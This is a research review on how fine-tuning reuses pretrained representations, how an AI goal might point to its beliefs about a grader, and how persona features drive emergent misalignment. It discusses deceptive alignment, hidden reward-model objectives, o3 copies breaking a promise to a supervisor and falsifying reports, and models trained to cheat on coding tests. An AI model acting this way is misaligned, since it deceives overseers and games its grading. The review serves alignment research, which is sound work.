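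The researchers then fine-tuned each network to work out the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The training questions used cities either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test questions mixed the two groups. The typical network got 89 per cent right on new questions of the kind it had trained on, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Testing only on the familiar kind would have given little sign of this failure.

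To test whether the internal map was responsible, they trained networks that received each city's true coordinates as part of their activations. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17 to 90 per cent, while shuffled coordinates gave no benefit. They also trained two poor networks to imitate a good one's activations, which raised their accuracy to 27 and 28 per cent, but imitating its outputs did not help. The first method also worked in a small language model, Pythia-160M, where it raised accuracy on questions that combine two facts from 22 to 40 per cent. Part of that gain came from limiting how far the activations could move, which alone raised accuracy to 26 per cent.

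A simple test of the pretrained networks partly predicted which would do well. The top tenth of its ranking contained 7 of the 15 best networks, compared with the one or two expected by chance. None of the geometric summaries that Yang and Park tried predicted this reliably, so they know that the representation matters but not which of its properties is responsible.

The poor networks could still learn the training questions because ordinary fine-tuning reshaped their representations. When the researchers penalised such changes, many of them could no longer learn those questions well, while good networks still could. Fine-tuning may therefore reuse a representation that suits the new task and alter one that doesn't. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024) found that GPT-2 needed ten times as many examples to learn an unfamiliar decision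 task from scratch, with no pretrained representation to reuse, and that it ended up depending on different attention heads.

### Similar activations, different features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, May 2026) seems to contradict the idea that fine-tuning leaves representations largely in place. Chopra fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, separately on four tasks. The activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in every layer tested. But when Chopra passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity between the feature values fell as low as 0.557.

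Both figures can be right, because activations often have a large part that is the same for every input. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation vector from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine between the two is 100/101, or about 0.99. The autoencoder first subtracts a constant, which here might be (10, 0, 0), leaving (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. Even a cosine of 0.96 allows a substantial change, since two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by 28 per cent of their length. So the high similarity of the raw activations is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed little.

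However, the fall to 0.557 is weak evidence that feature directions rotated. The measure compares how active each feature is, so it would also fall if fine-tuning made existing features active in new circumstances. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found this kind of change in a larger model, where fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted the values of a small subset of features.

The autoencoder may also exaggerate the change. It sets any feature below a threshold to zero, so with a threshold of 1, a drop from 1.05 to 0.95 would register as a drop from 1.05 to 0. Its labels are also not very stable. With the smallest autoencoder, 42.5 per cent of the most disrupted features in a model fine-tuned to call software tools looked unrelated to that task, compared with 12 per cent with the largest.

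One way to check an autoencoder is to retrain it on the changed model. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, repeatedly trained two models on their own output and trained matching copies on real text for comparison. An autoencoder from before this training became steadily worse at reconstructing the activations. Retraining it on the changed models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so much of the apparent breakdown had come from using an outdated autoencoder.

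In one of the two models, though, retraining did not restore everything. The features as a whole still held the information needed for various tasks, but the few most useful ones held less of it than before. A good reconstruction can hide such a change, because rotating a set of directions together leaves the space they cover the same. Retraining also lets the autoencoder follow a feature that has rotated, so successful retraining does not show that the feature stayed in place. It would help to match each retrained direction with its original, measure the angle between them, and steer the fine-tuned model with both.

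Some fine-tuning changes representations a great deal. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, reduced the similarity between its old and new activations to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also estimates that about 80 per cent of concepts disappeared. Unlike the similarity score, that estimate depends on an autoencoder, which had become worse at reconstructing the activations than guessing zero for all of them.

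### Abilities and goals

There is good evidence that fine-tuning for abilities often relies on what pretraining built. Frozen models gain almost as much from a few added vectors as from much larger changes to their weights, and transplanting a better representation improves later learning. There is much weaker evidence that a particular feature direction keeps an old use while gaining a new one. Ward and colleagues come closest to showing this, but they do not know what the direction was used for before. None of these experiments followed a direction through training to see whether its earlier readouts survived.

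None of them tested for a goal either. When a model backtracks, the prompt supplies the standard it is trying to meet, a correct answer to the question, even though switching from one approach to another looks like pursuing a goal of its own. Backtracking would be equally useful for solving a sum, planning a fraud or checking a safety report, so tracing it to the base model doesn't show what the reasoning model would pursue if the prompt left the choice open.

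## What it takes for a goal to rest on a shared representation

A language model trained on a lot of text about software testing can often predict which of two programs will pass a set of tests. Suppose further training rewards the model whenever its own program passes. It could learn many separate coding habits, or it could start choosing whatever it predicts will pass, in which case training would have turned the prediction into a goal.

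The argument that this can happen has four premises:

1. The network already represents some state of the world, because it needs to in order to predict.
2. The part of the network that selects actions can read this representation.
3. Training rewards actions that fit what the network represents.
4. Adding a readout is a smaller change than building a new representation.

Human evolution shows what happens when a suitable representation is missing. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that evolution selects for passing on genes, but early humans could not have learned from anything they saw or heard that DNA existed. Humans instead came to care about food, pain and company, which they could detect directly. Language models are more likely to have a suitable representation, because their training text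 describes users, developers and even the grading of AI systems.

### A pointer and a stored objective

Hubinger and colleagues considered a trained network that searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. After enough varied training, such a network has to take account of what its developers reward. Training might build the rewarded objective into the network's own. The network might instead learn what training rewards as a fact about the world and comply only to protect a different objective, a case they call deceptive alignment. Or training might change the network's objective so that it "points to" what the network has already learned about the rewarded one.

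A pointer can be shorter than a stored objective because the network fills in the details from its knowledge each time it uses the pointer. Storing those details in the objective from the start saves the network the time of working them out.

A pointer and a stored objective can produce identical behaviour until the network's knowledge changes. Suppose a model must either admit that it can't finish a task or break a promise to finish it. The model gives each option a score and chooses with probabilities proportional to e raised to the score. Admitting it can't finish starts with a score of 1, and breaking the promise starts with 0. A pointer adds the approval the model expects from its grader, which is 2 for the option the grader rewards and 0.2 for the other. A stored objective always adds 1.8 to breaking the promise.

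| Objective | What the model believes the grader rewards | Score for honesty | Score for breaking the promise | Chance of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer | Finished tasks | 1.2 | 2 | 31% |
| Stored | Finished tasks | 1 | 1.8 | 31% |
| Pointer | Honesty | 3 | 0.2 | 94% |
| Stored | Honesty | 1 | 1.8 | 31% |

If a goal is a pointer, a new belief changes the model's behaviour at once, without any change to the weights that select its actions. This could be useful, since a model whose goal pointed to what users want would serve them better as it learned more about them. But false information could also redirect the model. And a pointer to a grader's approval would have no definite target if the model concluded that nobody was grading.

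Hubinger and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that pointers face an obstacle. A network cannot point to a model of the rewarded objective until it has one, but by then it may already be complying for the sake of another objective, which leaves training little to correct. This requires that the other objective extend beyond the current round of training and that the network expect the threat of modification to end.

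### The network that looked for cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an early small case in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to train a network to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

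About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, that each roughly map the maze. In 11 of them, the active spot followed the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, the network's preferred move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 per cent. These 11 channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, with some other information mixed in.

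They also edited the channels by hand. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

This looks like a simple pointer. The edit changes where the network represents the cheese, and later layers find a route there around the walls. Mini and colleagues also calculated the difference between the activations with and without cheese. Subtracting it often made the network act as if the cheese were absent, but adding it did not increase cheese-seeking. That would make sense if the channels represent the cheese's location rather than how strongly the network pursues it.

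However, the network learned to locate the cheese and to seek it during the same training. The channels had no earlier use that we know of, so this is not an example of recruitment.

### Maps and plans in later agents

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, although nobody had built a planner into the agent. They could read its plans from the activations using probes, and editing those plans changed its behaviour. The plans emerged in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before moving.

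The evidence from language models is less direct. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a maze written as text and asked it to reach a goal square. A probe could reconstruct a rough map of the maze from the model's activations. On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal on this map, as were 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. The agent may therefore have been pursuing the goal with a faulty map.

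But the real maze explained the agent's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one. Two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid, so even a wrong map will fit many of the agent's mistakes by chance. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probe read the map, did not change the agent's moves, so a probe can evidently read information from a place where editing it has no effect on action.

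The agent also showed a preference that did not come from its instructions. In mazes with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one passed the key, it took that one and collected the key about two thirds of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An association learned for predicting text may have influenced the agent's actions. But the agent made few such mistakes, and the key would count as a goal only if the agent found new ways to reach it when the usual one was blocked.

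Sen Sharma and colleagues studied a coding model that provides clearer evidence that a represented goal can affect action, although the goal came from the prompt. When they changed what 250 attention heads read from the instructions, the model switched to the new task about 94 per cent of the time.

### Which representation does training reward?

Several representations can fit the same rewarded actions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a lamp that lights only if a button is pressed, ten seconds after the press. A system rewarded for light might aim at the light or at pressing the button, and it would press just as often either way. The maze network's training was ambiguous in a similar way because the cheese was always near the corner, and the network learned to seek both the cheese and the corner.

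Varied training can favour a general goal over habits. Suppose training has 1,000 units of effort to divide among different kinds of task. If there are 10 kinds and all the effort goes to habits, each kind gets 100 units. If 100 units instead go to learning a general method that helps on every task as much as 5 units of habit training, the other 900 go to habits and each kind gets the equivalent of 900/10 + 5 = 95 units, which is slightly worse. With 100 kinds, habits alone give each kind only 10 units, while including the general method gives 900/100 + 5 = 14.

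Hubinger and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why training might produce networks that search for good actions, but it applies equally to a readout of what a grader will accept. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion. In its mathematical model, which is a different one, reasoning about reward can start out very improbable and still dominate after sufficiently diverse training. Both are toy models, and real tasks may not all benefit equally from the same general method.

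### Why a readout may be easier to learn

Gradient descent gives a head start to a readout of an existing feature. Suppose a feature with value a affects an action through a readout of weight w, so that it contributes w × a, and training needs the contribution to be 1. With the error measured as half the squared difference, its slopes are:

Slope for w = (wa − 1) × a

Slope for a = (wa − 1) × w

If the feature already has the value 2 and the readout starts at 0, the slope for w is −2, so the readout grows quickly. If both are new and start at 0.01, both slopes are about −0.01, or 200 times smaller, so each grows slowly until the other is larger.

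There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can work through small changes. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest rank-one part of the weight changes recovered over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning. A rank-one change to a weight matrix reads along one direction and writes along another, as an added readout would. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 8,192 numbers are enough to specify a rank-one change, while an unrestricted change takes nearly 17 million.

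However, this finding is about abilities, and the direction the change reads may mix many features or match none the model had before. A habit can also be a small change. For example, a coding model might learn to mark difficult tests as skipped without representing a grader.

### Knowledge first, then a goal

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model in roughly the order that gene recruitment follows. They first taught it about errors made by reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit those errors.

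After training, the model did things it believed reward models rate highly, even though its training had never rewarded them. A readout of the model's beliefs about reward models would explain this more easily than separate habits would. The researchers also found knowledge of what reward models prefer in the model's representation of the AI assistant, the character it plays when it answers users. But they had set out to build a model with a hidden objective, so the experiment shows that training can produce one, not that ordinary training does.

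### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for such a goal in models trained on more ordinary rewards. They used four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that trained its abilities without safety training. They aimed to change what each copy believed about its grader without rewarding any action.

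They fine-tuned the copies on about 4,600 invented news articles, memos and textbooks for each preference they wanted to instil. These documents described what graders and other parties prefer but never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. They chose this over stating the preferences in the prompt, which would have been simpler, because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test.

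Højmark and colleagues taught one version of a model that the grader prefers coding style A and users prefer style B, and taught a second version the reverse. They made the preferences conflict because a model that learned only that graders like a certain style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please users.

Grader gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers B

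A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the other party. The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests and three matters of style, grew during reinforcement learning whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so the later copies of the model had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

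The researchers then used the method on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and a leadership that wanted honesty, and others swapped these preferences.

| Copy of o3 | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finished tasks | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
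|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave similar results. The method also detected a difference in models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one coding style, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

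If the late copy of o3 had a stored objective of finishing tasks, it would have broken its promise about equally often under both beliefs. Neither set of documents rewarded it for any action, yet its behaviour changed with what it believed about the grader. This suggests that the model uses that belief to select actions, as it would if its goal were a pointer to the belief.

The evidence is behavioural, though. Højmark and colleagues did not locate the belief or its readout inside o3, and training on the documents may have changed more than the belief. They studied only one reinforcement-learning run. Their measure also can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect another objective. Similarly, drivers who slow down for speed cameras act on a belief about the camera, but their goal is to avoid a fine.

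The paper cites some internal evidence from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model's representations of tasks that were easy to cheat on differed from those of other tasks, and the difference grew during training. Steering against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. A stronger test would block only the readout that affects actions. If the grader gap disappeared while the model still answered questions about graders correctly, researchers would have separated two uses of one belief, much as mutations separate the two functions of cytochrome c.

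### Could the representation be too imprecise?

A representation that is good enough for prediction might be too imprecise to aim at. In the gpt-oss-20b experiment, the probe usually placed the goal near its true square but often not on it. The map's accuracy also fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model had reasoned about its move. But accuracy in reading the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent, so the model may use the map only until it has chosen a move.

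Errors in a representation matter more when it is used to choose the best of many options. Suppose the reading of each option's value has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3, about the size of the interference from a hundred active features in the earlier example. If 100 options are equally good, the one with the highest reading will appear about 0.75 better than it is, and the choice will depend entirely on error. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the highest reading will be about 2.6 above average, of which only 0.2 is error. An imprecise representation can therefore guide the choice well when the options differ a lot, but not when they are nearly equal.

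### One goal or many?

A model that seems to have one goal may have a collection of responses to different situations. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the maze network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. o3's grader gap clearly rose on some coding tests, but the rise was uncertain on others. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of tasks.

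It can also be unclear what the goal is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as wanting a high reward on the current task. Changing a belief about the grader can't distinguish between motivations that lead to the same action.

A goal can also depend on several readouts. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped 122 attention heads from reading the instructions, the coding model could still carry out most of its tasks. Its performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250. Removing one readout might therefore leave a goal largely intact, much as mice survive without IRP1 because IRP2 does similar work.

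### When prediction and the goal conflict

Learning to predict better could change a model's goal. Suppose a model represents all graders with one feature, then learns separate features for automated tests and human reviewers. If the old readout responds mainly to the feature for automated tests, the model will start to favour passing tests over satisfying reviewers, even though the rewards have not changed.

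The goal could also distort prediction. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a part of a model trained directly to predict reward is selected for accuracy, even where a wrong prediction would lead to better actions. Training that rewards only the actions does not directly select for accuracy, so it can change a shared representation to raise the reward even if the model then predicts other things less well.

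The conflict need not be severe, because a model that seeks approval usually benefits from accurate beliefs about its grader. If missing a hidden test is ten times as bad as preparing for a test that doesn't exist, the model should prepare whenever the probability of a hidden test exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Training could produce this behaviour by making the model overestimate the probability, but it could also lower the threshold in the readout and leave the belief accurate.

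Højmark and colleagues think much heavier reinforcement learning could reshape a model's concepts until ordinary documents no longer match them. Researchers could check for this distortion by asking saved copies of a model to predict how a grader will judge other models' work. If those predictions became less accurate as the grader gap grew, the goal might be changing the belief it relies on.

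## Experiments in which narrow training draws on a shared persona representation

Several experiments suggest that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it reply to ordinary users using its representations of people who lie, mock and threaten. They come closer than any other experiments to showing that training recruits a representation that already has a use, though that representation may not be a goal.

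### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising dictators and recommending crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data.

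The control experiment used the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The two sets of examples imply different things about the code's author, who is careless or malicious when slipping insecure code to a customer but helpful when writing it for a class.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent across a wider set of 48. Percentages from studies with different questions are therefore hard to compare. In most of these studies, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment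 and at least 50 for coherence, which keeps gibberish out of the total.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) shows that bad advice, like bad code, can cause emergent misalignment. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, and so did a version without safety training. Using reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers also caused misalignment, even though a reward carries much less information than a worked example. Some of the resulting models took on a different persona in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy".

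To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations for pretraining text. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen. Then they steered the model with each feature and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

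The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so it was named the toxic persona feature. A persona feature is a direction that represents what kind of character is speaking or writing. Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. We would expect both results if fine-tuning made an existing direction active in new circumstances, because the original model already responded to it.

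According to Wang and colleagues, bad advice is more probable if a bad character is giving it, so training can reduce the model's error by making that persona more active. The behavior spreads because the persona also affects what the model writes about everything else.

The ten features have different effects, and several represent sarcasm, so the model does not simply switch to one villainous persona. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement.

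The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce the misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But the model that received health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one that received secure code. The broad misbehaviour is therefore at least partly separable from the habit of writing insecure code.

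This evidence leaves open whether fine-tuning also created new features, because an autoencoder trained before fine-tuning can show that an old feature became more active but could miss a new one. Wang and colleagues also did not check whether the toxic persona feature still served its original function after fine-tuning, such as helping the model process a villain's dialogue.

### Tracing the features to text about villains

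If pretraining creates persona features, some of the text that models learn from should activate them strongly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (August 2026) looked for such text in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first repeated the steering experiments on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B, associated with requests to play an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, made as many as 62 per cent of answers misaligned. Fine-tuning produced at most 35 per cent in any of the four models.

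Of 126 candidate features chosen by reading their descriptions, 25 could induce misalignment. Randomly chosen features that had also become more or less active during fine-tuning almost never induced it. But the size of a feature's increase in activity did not predict how well steering with it worked, so a large change in activity is poor evidence that a feature matters.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 of the effective features. They found stories and fan pages about dark villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and opinion pieces full of irony and mockery. The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so the web documents are a substitute for that data. The search shows what activates the features, but not what created them.

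Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not produce clear emergent misalignment. Even after the researchers cleaned up the documents and paired them with suitable questions, the misalignment rate peaked at 4.6 per cent, and at that peak 32 per cent of the answers were incoherent. They then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Fine-tuning on these raised the misalignment rate in Gemma 3 27B to 10.4 per cent, with slightly under 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Fine-tuning on similar material inspired by random documents produced a rate of only 4 per cent.

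The form of the training data matters as well as its content. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role instead of creating a new one. On this view, a story about a villain gives the model more practice at representing villains, while an example of an assistant answering like a villain changes which character the model uses for its own replies. The result doesn't settle whether they are right, because the effective examples differed from the documents in format and were also written by a language model.

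### Why the broad solution may be easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could satisfy its training by giving bad advice only about medicine. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, cite *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) as evidence that training can reach broad misalignment more easily than a failure confined to one area. Nadaf adds that a persona representation already present in the model would help explain why.

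A small calculation shows how training on one topic could affect answers on others. Suppose fine-tuning adds b + wm to the score of a bad answer. The term b applies to every question, as when a persona becomes active everywhere, and w is the weight on m, a feature that equals 1 for medical questions and 0 for others. If all the training examples are medical, the error has the same slope with respect to b and w, so both grow equally from zero. If the score must rise by 4 on medical questions, training ends with b = 2 and w = 2, and the score of a bad answer to a question about money rises by 2.

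The confined solution, b = 0 and w = 4, fits the training examples equally well but requires a larger change to the weights, since 4² = 16 while 2² + 2² = 8. Nothing pushes gradient descent toward it unless the training also includes good answers on other subjects. A stronger topic feature would reduce the spread. With m = 2, w grows twice as fast as b, and the increase on other questions is only 0.8.

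### A subspace found before the fine-tuning

Researchers who compare a model before and after fine-tuning risk choosing features that changed but didn't cause anything. Nadaf avoided this by fixing the representation in advance, in a single 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The representation is a subspace, the set of all vectors that can be made by combining a few chosen directions.

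To find the persona representation, Nadaf had the model write a set of answers and then read each one twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. The answer's words were identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code and sport, the four main directions of difference defined a subspace.

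The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Four random directions in a layer of 5,120 dimensions would give an overlap of about 0.0008. The part common to all four subjects overlapped by only 0.18 with a similar subspace for writing style, so it represents more than tone.

The main experiment removed this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a single direction, removal means subtracting the activations' component along it. For example, the activations (3, 1) have a value of 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so removal subtracts 2.6 times that direction.

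(3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08)

The value along (0.6, 0.8) is now 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. A readout along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) still gives 1.8.

Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7 per cent of answers misaligned. With the persona subspace removed, the figure was zero in all 83 groups of test questions. Removing a random subspace of the same size instead left the figure at 27.5 per cent. However, the random subspace probably carried much less of the model's activity than the persona subspace, and Nadaf did not run a control matched for activity.

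The reverse experiment added the subspace to the original model without fine-tuning. As more of it was added, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of answers remained coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

The timing of the removal made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model, only about 36 per cent of the misalignment disappeared. Either the finished model had other ways of producing bad answers, or removing the subspace at that stage was a weaker intervention.

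Blocking the same subspace in the weight updates, instead of the activations, had no effect. The misalignment rate was 26.6 per cent with the block and 26.7 without it. This is compatible with the activation result because a network can raise the value along a direction without changing any weight that writes along it. If some neurons already write in that direction, training can make them more active by changing their inputs.

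### Weak points in Nadaf's evidence

The test that defines emergent misalignment compares training on insecure code with training on the same code given an educational purpose, and it did not work in this model. Between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first training step, which raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more for insecure code than for the educational version. But the difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect common to both, and a first step on harmless conversation pointed more strongly towards misaligned answers than a first step on either kind of code.

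The evidence that different subjects share one persona is stronger inside the model than in its behaviour. Other researchers had made three models misaligned by training them on medical, financial and sporting advice. All three had changed internally in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also raised the probability of misaligned answers by more than the separate effects could explain, but the judge's scores did not confirm that using more subjects increased misalignment.

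### What prevention cost

Removing the persona subspace also eliminated the narrow bad advice that fine-tuning was meant to teach, with Nadaf's score for it falling from 0.902 to 0.000. At first sight, this suggests that the model could not learn to give reckless advice in one field without the persona.

However, the narrow score came from the same alignment ratings as the broad one, with a different threshold, so any intervention that made all the answers look better would have lowered the narrow score. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the intervention removed a harmful disposition, the ability to represent a bad character, or both.

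A separate experiment more directly measured the ability to portray a bad character, but it used a different subspace. Nadaf built this subspace from the weight changes in the three published misaligned models, then prevented a new fine-tuning run from changing the weights within it. The main measure was the average log probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. The constraint lowered this margin by 0.54, while an equally large random constraint lowered it by 0.15. The rate of answers judged misaligned fell only slightly, from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent.

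A similar margin for depicting a capable bad author on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, but was 9.56 with the random constraint. This looks like damage to an existing use. However, the 9.31 and 3.50 figures both come from fine-tuned models, so the constraint may partly have prevented an increase that ordinary fine-tuning would have caused.

Nadaf suspects that the activation subspace and the weight subspace are two aspects of one structure, but nobody has measured how they are related. The fall to 3.50 is therefore not evidence about what happened when Nadaf removed the activation subspace.

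### Leakage between overlapping features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose a different reason why the effects of narrow training spread. When feature directions overlap, strengthening one feature can also strengthen its neighbours.

Suppose fine-tuning strengthens a target feature, such as the one for insecure code, by moving the activations h a distance α along the feature's direction, d_target.

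Δh ≈ αd_target

The reading of another feature j, whose direction is dⱼ, then changes by:

Δfⱼ = dⱼ · Δh ≈ α(dⱼ · d_target)

If α is 2, the second feature's reading rises by about 0.42 when the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.209, and by about 0.09 when the similarity is 0.047. This can happen even if no training example requires the second feature.

To test this, Minegishi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find 100 features associated with insecure code and 100 associated with toxic language. They averaged the highest similarities between the two groups and did the same for secure code.

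| Model | Similarity of insecure-code and toxic features | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Similarity of secure-code and toxic features | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.209 | 97 | 0.047 | 56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.173 | 63 | 0.044 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.139 | 6 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.303 | 35 | 0.045 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.168 | 81 | 0.076 | 11 |

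In every model, insecure-code features were closer to toxic features than secure-code features were, and insecure code caused more misalignment than secure code did. Among the three Gemma models, those with higher similarity also gave more misaligned answers. But Llama had by far the highest similarity and gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss-20b. Across all five models, the correlation between similarity and the number of misaligned answers is about 0.03.

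The derivation can still hold, because α may differ between models, but then similarity alone predicts little. The results for secure code also fit the derivation poorly. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity for secure code was less than a quarter of that for insecure code, but secure code produced more than half as many misaligned answers.

Minegishi and colleagues also mixed secure and insecure training examples and removed the half whose features were closest to toxic ones. Gemma 2 2B then gave 57 misaligned answers instead of 87. It gave 84 when they removed half the examples at random, and 59 when a language model chose which examples to remove.

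The model predicted insecure code about as well after the geometric filter as after random removal, which is some evidence that the filter did not succeed merely by removing the insecure code. Still, the filter may remove examples that suggest a bad author, which would reduce misalignment whether or not features leak. Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational, because they did not change the overlap between features and measure the result.

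### Collapse of the persona model

In May 2026, Costa and Vicente proposed that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to represent different characters. They call this persona-model collapse. If they are right, changing a shared structure for one function impairs another, as in adaptive conflict.

In one experiment, models answered a 30-item questionnaire about morality as each of 100 characters, ten times per question, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme answers 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Across four model families, a measure of how consistently each character answered the same question fell by 75 per cent after insecure code and 60 per cent after secure code, so most of the loss also occurred with harmless fine-tuning.

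A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's results. Its score on a broad knowledge test did not fall detectably, and it answered all 300 questions in a simple lookup task correctly.

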